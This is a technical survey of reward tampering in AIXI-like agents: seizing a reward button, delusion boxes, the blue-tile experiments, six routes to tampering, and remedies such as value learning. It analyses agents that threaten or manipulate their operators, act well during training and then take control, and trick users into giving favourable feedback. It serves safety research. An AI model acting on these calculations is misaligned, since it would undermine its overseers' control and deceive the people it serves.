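| Seizure takes 20 cycles | 180 cycles |
| Seizure succeeds with probability 0.85 | 170 cycles |
| Seizure succeeds with probability 0.8 | Never |
| Cycles after a failed seizure pay 0.8 | 54 cycles |

Lowering the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8 removes the incentive, while doubling the time needed only doubles the threshold. In the last row, the operators let the robot go back to work after a failed attempt. This lowers the threshold from 90 cycles to about 54, because the agent no longer risks all its future rewards.

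Discounting has the same effect as a short horizon. If there is no last cycle and each cycle's reward counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, seizure is better when $0.9\,\gamma^{10} > 0.8$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.988.

In the basic example, if seizing the button is worthwhile at all, AIXI should start immediately, because each cycle of delay earns 0.8 from work but loses 0.9 in expected reward at the end. Waiting can be better if it improves the odds. Suppose that ten cycles of ordinary work would also let the robot watch the operator's routine, making success certain. With 100 cycles left, waiting yields 8 from the work, nothing during the seizure and 80 afterwards, for a total of 88, compared with an expected 81 from seizing at once. During those ten cycles of work, the robot behaves exactly like one that has no interest in the button.

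These probabilities are AIXI's own estimates. If it wrongly believes that seizing control of its percepts would succeed only half the time, it may keep working and never learn that its estimate was wrong.

### Control of the observations

Since observations have no value of their own, the robot would gain nothing by hanging a photograph of sorted shelves in front of its camera, and it might lose reward. In the two-lever example, an agent that covered its camera and missed the lamp would lose 0.0875 in expected reward, even though both levers would give the same rewards as before.

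Everitt and colleagues give the general rule that if something can affect reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. Images that only the robot sees affect reward only in this way, so AIXI has a reason to keep its lens clean.

Images affect the reward directly when someone else uses them to assign it. Africa and Ting describe a 2017 experiment in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. If the robot and its supervisor share a camera, a misleading image may bring more reward but less information, and AIXI would have to weigh the two. A delusion box, a hypothetical device that rewrites percepts before the agent receives them, would let AIXI control both the observation and the reward.

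### Hutter's warning and the reward button

Hutter himself warned in his 2005 book (pp. 238–239) that a sufficiently intelligent agent might get more reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening the people who teach it. He regarded this as a social problem that any successful AI would raise, whether or not it resembled AIXI, because anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) reports this passage alongside Daniel Dewey's similar 2011 argument that reinforcement learners may alter their environment to increase their reward.

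Hutter is right that AIXI is not the only agent able to manipulate people, but the way AIXI receives reward also gives it a motive to do so. The teacher's approval reaches AIXI only as a number, and a frightened teacher can send the same number as a satisfied one.

He was less worried about direct hacking. He wrote that if there were no people to manipulate, AIXI might hack into its reward feedback, but it would probably resist, as most people resist hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run. In his 2012 overview, Hutter considered a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery level and physical condition with marks from a teacher. He again thought the robot was unlikely to hack its reward, because it would die and lose its future rewards. He gave no such reassurance about the robot manipulating or threatening its teacher.

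This argument applies to hacks that shorten the agent's life. If the robot neglects its battery after seizing the button and stops for good after cycle 50, the seizure is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, compared with 80 for a hundred cycles of work. But the robot could seize the button and also charge its battery. Once it controls the button, it loses no reward while charging.

Everitt and colleagues recall experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. An agent that plans over a long horizon would press the button too, but it would also eat so that it could keep pressing it. Hutter's comparison with drugs is therefore a good reason to expect AIXI to avoid careless hacking, but a weak reason to expect it to avoid hacking altogether.

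Demski and Garrabrant conclude more firmly in *Embedded Agency* that AIXI will take control of its reward. In their example, AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like, hoping that it will use its intelligence to work out what they want. AIXI instead uses that intelligence to take control of the button, since this is an even better way to maximize reward. They warn that such a system may behave as intended during training and plan to take control after deployment, much like the robot that first watches the operator for ten cycles.

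They state this without conditions, but the 90-cycle example shows that it needs some. If the horizon is short or the button is well protected, the agent does better by working out what the programmers want. Their conclusion is most convincing for an agent with a very long horizon, because the agent gives up a fixed amount to seize the button, while the gain grows with every cycle.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider building the button into the agent, as a box that issues rewards based on what is happening. The box could be intelligent and defend itself by punishing any attempt to modify it. They expect an agent that understands the situation to try to take control anyway. In AIXI's terms, the box is still part of the environment, even if it sits inside the robot's casing, because it issues the reward before the agent receives it.

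Punishment increases the horizon needed to make the seizure worthwhile. Suppose the box can send rewards as low as −1 and does so in each of the ten cycles of the seizure. The seizure is then worth $0.9(N-10) - 10$, and the threshold rises from 90 cycles to 190. If the box could also lower the chance of success to 0.8, it would remove the incentive at any horizon, but it would have to remain that effective against an agent that keeps looking for better methods.

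### Can a chess program blackmail its programmers?

A common objection is that none of this applies to the AI systems people build. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only choose chess moves, so it could not have blackmailed its programmers no matter how much computing power it had.

The objection is correct about Deep Blue, and the derivation allows for it. The upper bound shows that no policy can beat one that secures the maximum reward, but it doesn't show that such a policy exists. An agent can seize control of its reward only if its actions can affect the source of that reward. Deep Blue's moves changed the position on the board, which decided the result, and the programmers' fears and secrets had no part in that process.

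*Agent Incentives* (2021) makes this precise with diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. A diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control some variable $X$ if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to the agent's utility. The paper compares two designs for a system whose choices influence users' opinions. In one, such a chain runs through the opinions to the system's utility, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The other design has no such chain, so the system has no incentive to change users' opinions.

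"Admits" means only that the incentive exists for some choice of the probabilities behind the arrows. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but never prove that one exists. In every row of the table above, for example, the robot's arm can reach the button, but the robot has no reason to try when the seizure succeeds only 80 percent of the time.

Designers may also be wrong about which paths exist. Everitt and colleagues report that a player in some versions of Super Mario can use a bug to run arbitrary code by making particular moves within the game. A capable enough agent could use such code to set its own score, even though it can only take the actions of an ordinary player. AIXI might also look for a path that doesn't exist in the real world, because its hypotheses include worlds in which some strange series of chess moves persuades the operator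 to press the button. The combined weight of these hypotheses may be tiny, but AIXI would test them if it expected more total reward from testing than from not testing.

The objection becomes weaker as the agent's range of actions grows. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reinforcement learning theory normally assumes that the agent can affect only what the reward mechanism measures, not the mechanism itself. But for a general AI system, the computer that stores the reward values is part of the world in which the system acts.

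Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, try to give an agent like AIXI as little opportunity to take control of its reward as a chess program has. Their variant operates in a set-up where intervening in the outside world cannot affect its reward. They show, under an assumption they also examine empirically, that the agent eventually learns this and so has no incentive to shape the outside world. It learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. The agent still maximizes the reward it receives, so its safety depends on the set-up really preventing outside interventions from affecting that reward.

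### Which boundary assumptions does each step use?

The equal-value argument uses two of the four assumptions in AIXI's boundary. The first is that actions are inputs, so percepts depend on the history and the action but not on the policy that chose the action. The second is that nothing can alter the policy. Suppose two environments give every percept the same probability after every history and action, but one contains a magnet that damages the agent's memory in cycle 50. From then on, a different rule produces the agent's actions in that environment, so the agent's total reward may differ between the two.

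The upper bound requires only that the channel have a fixed limit on reward. If an agent could raise that limit by tampering, no policy would be unbeatable, but tampering would become more attractive.

The 90-cycle comparison treats AIXI's actions as inputs, because AIXI has to calculate the results of working and of seizing control before choosing between them. It also assumes that the environment can't change AIXI's policy, so the reward calculated for seizing control leaves out the chance that the operators respond by rewriting AIXI's program.

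The agent doesn't need more computing power than its world for any of these steps. Africa and Ting's proof applies to small decision problems that an ordinary computer can solve. More computing power may help an agent find a path to the button and estimate its chances, but it doesn't change the comparison between seizing the button and working.

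## What do AIXI-like agents do when they can rewrite their own percepts?

The robot that seized its reward button had to give up ten cycles of work and might have failed. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, removed both obstacles by considering an agent that can use a "delusion box" to change each percept just before receiving it. They compared four agents that plan as AIXI does but have different goals, and argued that three of them would use the box to deceive themselves.

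In this part of the paper, nothing can alter the agent's code, so the agent stays outside its world, as AIXI does. Any self-deception therefore has to come from its goal and its control over its percepts. A later part, on embedded agents, lets the environment read and rewrite the code.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment contains everything the designers care about, such as the warehouse, the parcels and the supervisor. Its percepts pass through the delusion box on their way to the agent. Each action also has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program for the box. If the inner environment sends the percept $e_t$ and the agent has chosen the program $d_t$, the agent receives

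$$e'_t = d_t(e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that returns every percept unchanged. The parcel-sorting robot could replace this program with one that keeps the camera image and sets the reward to 1, or with one that also replaces the image.

The inner environment cannot read the program, so the supervisor can't react to it. Ring and Orseau chose this simplification to emphasize how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. They regard the box as an abstraction of physical shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues rewards. In a real robot, such shortcuts would take time and might fail, so the box isolates what an agent would do if tampering were instant and always worked.

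AIXI's formula applies here unchanged. The box is on the environment's side of the boundary, so it and the inner environment together form a single environment that receives actions and returns percepts. The agent isn't told that the box exists and has to infer from its history that one part of each action changes its percepts directly.

### How sure of the box must a reward-seeker be?

Ring and Orseau describe each agent by a prior, a set of weights for future cycles and a utility function that scores histories. The reward-seeking agent scores a history by its latest reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and gives equal weight to each of the next $m$ cycles. AIXI is this agent with the universal prior.

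Let $P$ be the agent's belief that its environment contains a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per cycle that it would get in such an environment without using the box. Ring and Orseau compare the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If the box exists, using it brings a reward of 1 in every cycle. If it doesn't, the attempt might bring nothing, so using the box is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Leaving it alone brings $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which makes at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$ per cycle. The agent therefore uses the box if

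$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The belief must exceed 0.56 if honest work yields an average reward of 0.2 per cycle, and 0.83 if it yields 0.8. The threshold approaches 1 as the reward from honest work approaches the maximum, because the box can then add almost no reward.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and an agent may use the box on much weaker evidence. Suppose that honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle whether or not there is a box, that 100 cycles remain, and that testing for a box uses one cycle, which goes unrewarded if there is none. The expected total reward is then $100P + 79.2(1-P)$ with a test and 80 without one. The agent tests if $P$ is above about 0.04, far below 0.83, because a failed test loses only one cycle's reward.

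The argument still holds only if the agent's belief reaches some threshold. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to reach it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument and adds that exploration can bring the belief as close to 1 as necessary. He also notes that the argument does not depend on AIXI's particular prior.

But a prior can stop an agent from exploring, as in the example of the lever that nobody pulls. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a master's thesis, presents a program that runs small approximations of AIXI in a web browser. In one demonstration, the agent starts in the corner of a maze, where it loses 1 point per cycle by waiting. It believes that the neighbouring squares are probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per cycle forever, so it waits for the whole simulation, although the maze contains no traps. A similar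 prior could keep AIXI away from a delusion box.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The other three agents use the same planning formula with different scores and weights.

| Agent | Score | Future cycles that count | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward | The next $m$, equally | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts first satisfy a fixed goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before | Produces percepts that satisfy the goal |
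| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each correct prediction of the next percept | The next $m$, equally | Produces a predictable series |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the total prior weight of the environments that fit the history | Only the cycle $m$ steps ahead | No consistent use |

The goal-seeking agent has no reward to falsify, but its goal is a condition on percepts, and the box can produce percepts that meet it. Each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If the goal takes $\ell$ cycles to achieve without the box and the shortest series of percepts that satisfies it has length $s$, the agent uses the box once its belief in the box exceeds $2^{s-\ell}$. Suppose the robot's goal is to see an empty conveyor belt. Clearing the belt takes 10 cycles and the box can show an empty belt in one, so the agent uses the box if its belief exceeds $2^{-9}$, or about 0.2 percent. If the box saves only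 one cycle, the belief must exceed one half.

The prediction-seeking agent gains from the box because it makes mistakes while learning about the world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the weight of the environments still consistent with the history. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, the agent can expect up to about 1,000 errors before it knows that environment well. Many environments contain a delusion box, so their combined weight is much larger. If it is $2^{-20}$, about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that it has a box. It can then avoid all further errors by programming the box to repeat one percept forever.

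In a deterministic world this advantage is temporary, because an agent that kept watching the real percepts would eventually predict them just as well. But the agent starts using the box long before then, and after that it no longer receives the evidence it would need to learn to predict them.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker's use of the box to human drug use, but they note that the agent can still reason and receive information. It only has to change its reward, so it can still watch the warehouse through its camera. The goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations, which blinds them. This seems at least as serious for their builders as what the reward-seeker does, though a blind agent would also find it harder to defend its box.

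The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. The box helps little with this, because the agent wrote the program and knows what it will output. Every environment that contains the box predicts the same percepts, so seeing them rules out none of those environments. With the weights from the last example, an agent that watches only its own program can never bring the total in its score below $2^{-20}$. If it observes the inner environment, it can bring the total down towards $2^{-1000}$, the weight of the true environment alone.

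Ring and Orseau argue only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box consistently, so it may still experiment with the box to learn how it works. Their argument covers only a variant that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and Hibbard describes the arguments about the other three agents as incomplete proofs in formal notation. The argument about the reward-seeker is still strong, because it requires only the inequality above and enough evidence that the box exists.

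### Noise and the knowledge-seeker

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard puts two conditions on the knowledge-seeker's immunity. The agent may prefer real observations if the programs in the box cannot generate random ones and if the agent cannot already predict the environment.

Suppose such a box can show 256 patterns of static, all equally likely. Each pattern divides the probability of the history by 256, so an agent that gets more utility from less probable histories does well in every cycle. It learns nothing about the rest of the world, because every plausible hypothesis gave the pattern the same probability. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker appears vulnerable to this because it chooses actions to make its percepts as unpredictable as possible.

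Aslanides compared two agents that seek unpredictable percepts with a third that seeks to reduce its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. The first two became "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while the third explored normally. Noise is always surprising, but it does not change the weights of the hypotheses, so it does not raise the third agent's score. This improved knowledge-seeker should also ignore random output from a delusion box.

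In another of his experiments, the only source of noise was a dispenser that gave out rewards at random. The two noise-seekers settled on it and collected more reward on average than the approximation of AIXI, which was trying to maximize reward. Aslanides had expected AIXI's result to be an upper limit for agents with the same beliefs. He thought a fault in the planner was unlikely and left the result unexplained. This is a reason to treat the program's results with some caution, including those on wireheading.

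Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but their argument supports only the narrower claim that such an agent has little reason to deceive itself. It would also have no reason to do a task such as sorting parcels. Hibbard objects that the agent's utility function is very specialized, while designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents built for many different tasks. He proposes basing utility on a model of the world instead of on percepts.

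### A tile that rewrites the reward

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) ran a very small experiment in which an agent could delude itself about its reward. The agent chose one of 20 states, each combining one of five situations in the world with one of four ways of treating the reward: leaving it unchanged, reversing its sign, always returning −3, or always returning 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3. The reward-maximizing agent always chose a state in which the reward was fixed at 3.

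The agent made a single choice, could go directly to any state, and had a model of what each delusion did. The experiment therefore confirms the comparison between honest and falsified rewards, but doesn't test whether an agent would discover how to falsify them.

In Aslanides's experiment, the agent had to travel to a place where it could delude itself by rewriting its percepts. The agents move on a grid of open squares and walls, where they can go in four directions or stand still. They observe only which neighbouring squares are walls. A dispenser somewhere on the grid gives a large reward at random. In the standard version, the grid is 10 squares wide and the dispenser gives the reward three times in four.

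The agents plan by sampling possible futures, as in Veness and colleagues' approximation, but don't consider all programs. In the simpler of the two models, each hypothesis places the dispenser on a different square. If an agent stands on a square and receives no reward, it lowers the weight of the hypothesis that the dispenser is there.

To demonstrate wireheading, Aslanides added a blue tile to a similar grid. Once the agent steps on it, the usual reward in every later percept is replaced by the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely, about $10^{16}$. The agent begins by looking for the dispenser, but heads straight for the blue tile when the tile comes within its planning horizon of six cycles. Afterwards it does nothing useful, since every action brings the same enormous reward.

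The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stepped on one, so its model must already include what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's argument, the agent has to learn about the box from its percepts. The demonstration skips this learning and shows only the planning. It also shows that a short horizon can keep an agent from heading for the tile, since the agent doesn't consider tiles more than six steps away when it plans.

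### Six routes to a higher reward

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) extended this program in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They first classified the ways an agent could tamper with the process that leads from the world to its reward, and their diagrams show six. They call an agent partially embedded if it can directly affect parts of this process.

| What the agent changes | When this can raise its reward | Tested |
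|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | In every design they consider | Yes |
| The reward function, which assigns a reward to each state of the world | In every design they consider | Yes |
| The observation | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| The observation function, which turns states of the world into observations | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| The agent's stored belief about the world | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
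| The rule that updates this belief | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

An agent can get the same reward by changing a signal or by changing the function that produces it. A cleaning robot could hold its dirt reading at zero, or alter the sensor so that every floor produces a reading of zero.

Which routes are attractive depends on the robot's design. A robot that loses points for seeing dirt has a reason to cover its camera, but one rewarded for the true state of the floor gains nothing by doing so. Designers might instead reward the robot for what it believes about the floor, since a robot with sensible beliefs knows that dirt remains when it isn't looking. Majha and colleagues reply that a robot with access to its own memory could edit the belief. It could also replace the routine that forms its beliefs with one that always concludes that the floor is clean.

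This classification matches the boundary between AIXI and its environment fairly well. The first four routes affect the percept before the agent receives it, so AIXI can use them if its actions can reach the equipment. The last two alter the agent's memory or program, which cannot be altered in the AIXI model. The reward function in the table belongs to the environment, unlike AIXI's function $r(\cdot)$.

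Majha and colleagues distinguish all six routes from specification gaming, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing it. In their example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled one spot to collect points and never finished the race. They conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming are the only two kinds of misalignment between an agent and its designers. Africa and Ting instead treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that the two problems need different remedies, because a better reward function may stop an agent from circling but does not help if the agent controls the measurement.

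Majha and colleagues ran their experiments on grids of 7 to 20 squares a side and gave each blue tile one of four effects. The first was Aslanides's original effect on the reward signal. The second changed the reward function so that every square gave the maximum reward. The third replaced all percepts with ones in which the agent seemed to be surrounded by gold, the most rewarding observation. The fourth changed the observation function so that every square appeared to contain gold.

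The paper reports that the agents behaved as the diagrams predicted, although those with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity. Agents with a long enough planning horizon took it consistently. The paper gives no success rates or numbers of runs, so readers can't tell how often weaker agents missed the tile or how long the planning horizon needed to be.

The four results are also not very independent, because after reaching any of the tiles, the agent receives a very high reward whatever it does. AIXI therefore faces nearly the same choice with each tile, and the tiles differ mainly in what the agent sees afterwards. The results show that the program can represent four kinds of tampering, but they add little to the evidence that a reward-maximizer would choose to tamper.

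Everitt and Hutter's small experiment tested the theory of wireheading a few months before Aslanides's demonstration, which Majha and colleagues believed was the only experimental test before their own. Everitt and Hutter's experiment also avoids one difficulty with the blue tile.

### Does a reward of $10^{16}$ prove too much?

The blue tile gives vastly more reward than the dispenser ever could, which seems to break AIXI's fixed limit on reward. Setting the limit at $10^{16}$ and dividing every reward by that number fixes the mismatch. If the dispenser gives 100, its reward becomes $10^{-14}$ and the tile's becomes 1. The grid is then a proper environment for AIXI, but an agent that doesn't tamper gets almost no reward, so it has the strongest possible reason to tamper.

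A stricter test would let the dispenser give the maximum reward too. In each cycle, the dispenser would give 1 with probability 0.75, while the tile would give 1 every cycle after the agent arrives. An agent on the dispenser with a horizon of six cycles expects a total reward of 4.5 if it stays. If the tile is $d$ steps away and the agent gets no reward while walking, leaving yields $6-d$, so the agent leaves only if the tile is one step away. It would need a horizon of more than 24 cycles to leave for a tile six steps away. If the tile instead gave $10^{16}$, the agent would leave for any tile it could reach with at least one cycle left.

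The demonstration's main result would probably hold under this change. Aslanides's agent was still searching when it noticed the tile, so it had not yet found a good source of honest reward. A guaranteed reward of 1 within a few steps would have been better than continuing an uncertain search. In Everitt and Hutter's experiment, the agent also chose falsified rewards, even though they could not exceed the highest honest one. But an agent that already has a good source of honest reward might behave very differently with a capped tile, and the AIXIjs experiments don't cover that case.

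Such a large number may also distort the agent's search for a plan. The planner divides each plan's estimated reward by the range of possible rewards, then adds a bonus for plans it has rarely tried. If the range includes $10^{16}$, all plans that avoid the tile score almost the same before the bonus, so the choice between them depends on it. If the range doesn't include $10^{16}$, one sampled future that contains the tile is enough to overwhelm the bonus. Aslanides describes both problems for one of his knowledge-seeking agents, whose scores have no upper limit.

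### Can AIXI influence its reward?

Majha and colleagues define a dualistic agent as one whose action has a causal arrow only to the environment's state. They give AIXI as an example and say that it "cannot influence the observation, reward, or belief nodes". For the reward, this contradicts the standard model and the equations at the start of their own paper. Those equations make the probability of each percept, including its reward, depend on the agent's actions. If AIXI could not influence its reward, it would have nothing to maximize.

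On a more charitable reading, AIXI influences its reward only indirectly, by changing the state of the world, which then determines the reward. But the definition then depends on whether someone's diagram places a given object in the state or in the reward signal, and AIXI's formula doesn't distinguish the two. For example, the parcel-sorting robot could cut the cable that connects it to its reward button and attach its own switch. The robot would still be dualistic if the cable counts as part of the state, but partially embedded if the cable counts as part of the reward signal.

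Majha and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when they call the boundary between the state and the observation a difficult modelling choice. In their experiments, for example, stepping on a blue tile is an ordinary move on the grid, and it changes the rewards that follow, just as stepping on the dispenser does. The agent approximates AIXI, and nothing on the grid can alter its memory or program, so the experiments show a dualistic agent tampering with its percepts. Ring and Orseau describe the same arrangement more simply, treating the world and the delusion box as one environment with an unusual property.

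The paper's definition of wireheading has the same difficulty. Majha and colleagues call a partially embedded agent wirehead-vulnerable if, in every environment except some they set aside as simple, the policies available to it differ from those available to a dualistic agent. They call it strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policies in common. But these sets contain the policies an agent could follow, whether or not it would choose them, so a robot that can reach its reward cable but has no reason to touch it would still count as vulnerable.

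They concede that they do not yet know how to tell the two classes of agent apart. They also note that the definition may count some welcome behaviour as wireheading, such as an agent repairing a reward function that its designers got wrong.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the AIXIjs experiments with a stronger planner, a capped reward or a count of successes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes a more demanding kind of test, using environments where a delusion box arises naturally from the rules of the world. In a detailed enough physics simulation, for example, an agent might learn to alter the light around it and so distort what it sees. The agent would have to discover this opportunity, whereas the blue tile is already in the model.

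The closest recent experiment uses agents that learn by trial and error and do not plan as AIXI does. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained them with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, in a small grid world where they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three "needs" that grew over time, and received reward whenever a need fell. In some runs they had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

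The agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. These results resemble the blue tile case, but Metoyer shows that abandoning the task was a mistake even by the agents' own measure of reward.

The needs start at a combined level of 0.75. Lowering them gives the agent reward, and raising them takes away the same amount, so they can add at most 0.75 to its total. Reaching the goal adds up to 1 more. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the agent could have earned at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then solving the task, but the trained agents earned about 0.7. Their behaviour remained close to random, so Metoyer describes them as failing to learn the task, not simply as learning to tamper. A penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough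 to restore success in all 20 runs.

A perfect planner in this world would have tampered briefly and then gone to the goal. Metoyer's result is therefore evidence about how such agents learn and does not confirm Ring and Orseau's argument. It also shows that whether an agent still has a reason to do the task after tampering depends on how the reward is limited. A delusion box gives the maximum reward in every cycle, so the agent can gain nothing more by doing the task. The reset gives the full reward only once, so an agent that has used it still has a reason to open the door.

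## What changes if the goal is something other than the reward received?

An AIXI-like agent uses a delusion box because its score depends on its percepts. Several theorists have tried to remove this motive by having the agent maximize something other than the reward it receives. Their agents still stand outside the world and exchange actions and percepts with it.

In each cycle, a cleaning robot can either clean the floor, which works with probability 0.9, or hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera, which always works but leaves the floor dirty. A program checks the camera image and sends a reward of 1 if the floor looks clean and 0 otherwise. Cleaning has an expected reward of 0.9 and hanging the photograph has a reward of 1, so an AIXI agent controlling the robot hangs the photograph. The robot's owner wanted a clean floor and meant the reward only to indicate whether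 it was clean.

### Reward as evidence

Perhaps the agent could treat the reward as evidence about what its owner wants. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this evidence is ambiguous. When people send a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

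Michael Cohen explains the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as its reward. According to what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. According to the proximal model, it equals the number the camera sees. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models give the past rewards the same probability, so these rewards cannot change their relative weights:

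$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{past})}{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{past})}=\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}$$

Cohen and colleagues had already described the same ambiguity in their 2021 paper on an unambitious agent. The reward could be what an operator gives or what a computer has stored, and both descriptions can be accurate if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

The agent can test the two models by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera and seeing which number it gets as its reward. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. This result is almost inevitable, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The photograph serves as the same test for the cleaning robot.

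Cohen makes four assumptions to conclude that an advanced agent would run such a test:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- Its prior does not make the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
- Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain from them.

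Suppose the cleaning robot has 100 cycles left and gives the proximal model a weight of $P$. Trying the photograph for one cycle is worth $100P + 89.1(1-P)$, while cleaning throughout is worth 90, so the robot tries the photograph if $P$ exceeds about 8 percent. Cohen doesn't think every agent must behave this way, and he has designed one that violates the second assumption. As for the third assumption, the distal model is much simpler for a chess program, because the proximal model would require a description of the computer that scores its games. But an agent that already has to model cameras and computers can add the proximal model with little extra complexity.

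Designers might cover the camera during training and press a button to signal that rewards given while it is covered don't count. Cohen replies that the proximal model then needs only one more clause, that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough such exceptions might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like people to investigate this.

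The ambiguity affects only predictions in AIXI's case, because AIXI maximizes received reward under either model. If an agent instead infers its goal from rewards, the goal is ambiguous too. Its designers then have to assume something about what the rewards refer to, or specify the goal without using rewards.

### Scoring the whole history

Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent, which he described in 2011, needs no reward signal. It has a fixed utility function $U$ that scores complete histories, and it chooses the action with the highest expected score:

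$$a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\,U(h)$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far, $h$ runs over its possible continuations up to the last cycle, and the agent chooses its later actions by the same rule. The agent computes the score on its own side of the boundary, so it has no external reward device to seize.

The agent's observations still come from the environment. If $U$ counts images of a clean floor, the photograph is worth 1 and cleaning 0.9, as before.

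A history also contains the agent's actions, and a utility function can use them. Everitt and colleagues note that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is always a suitable utility function, one that assigns utility only as long as the agent has followed that policy. The cleaning robot would then gain nothing from the photograph. They concede that this is hardly practical, because a designer who could write down the right policy could install it directly. A useful utility function would assign high utility to a clean floor however the robot achieved it, but not when a smeared lens or a switched-off lamp only hides the dirt.

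Dewey also proposed an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from its history. This agent, called a value learner, chooses

$$a_k=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* introduces the design with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to someone's workplace or home. The drone scores each possible future with the utility functions that would be plausible if that future happened, then weights the score by the chance of bringing that future about.

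The main difficulty is the rule $P(U\mid h)$, which turns a history into beliefs about the goal. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a cleaning robot's owner wants the whole house cleaned and a 20 percent chance that she cares only about the hall. The robot can always clean the hall but manages the whole house only half the time. If it asks her an honest question, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. It could instead catch her in a hurry and ask, "Just the hall, then?", to which she always says yes. If the rule counts that yes as proof that she cares only about the hall, the robot's expected utility is 1.

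A better rule would take into account that she would have said yes in either case. The odds would stay at 80 to 20, and trying to clean the whole house would again be worth 0.6, so the robot would gain nothing by asking the leading question. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls this kind of learning process uninfluenceable and compares it to Bayesian updating. Its example of an influenceable process is an algorithm that asks a user for a secret password and is indirectly rewarded when the user enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm an incentive to tell the user the password.

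### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard started from the way he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from his mental model of them instead of from what he sees. His 2012 agent likewise first learns a model of its environment and then scores the states in that model. The model is the program that best explains the history $h$, taking into account the program's prior probability $\rho(q)$:

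$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Such a program has internal states that the agent can't observe directly. If $z$ is a possible series of these states, the utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_\lambda(h,z)$$

where $u_\lambda$ is the designer's score, expressed in terms of the learned model. If the cleaning robot's model has a variable for whether the floor is clean, cleaning is worth 0.9. The photograph is worth 0, because the model predicts that the floor behind it will stay dirty.

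Hibbard's worked example shows why such an agent would also want accurate observations. The environment has three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which serves as a delusion box. The hidden variable always repeats the value that one of the visible variables had a cycle earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. That visible variable usually follows a fixed pattern but has a 1 percent chance of deviating in each cycle. After overwriting its observations for 100 cycles, an agent that knew the rules would guess correctly only about two times in three, so it does better by leaving the box alone.

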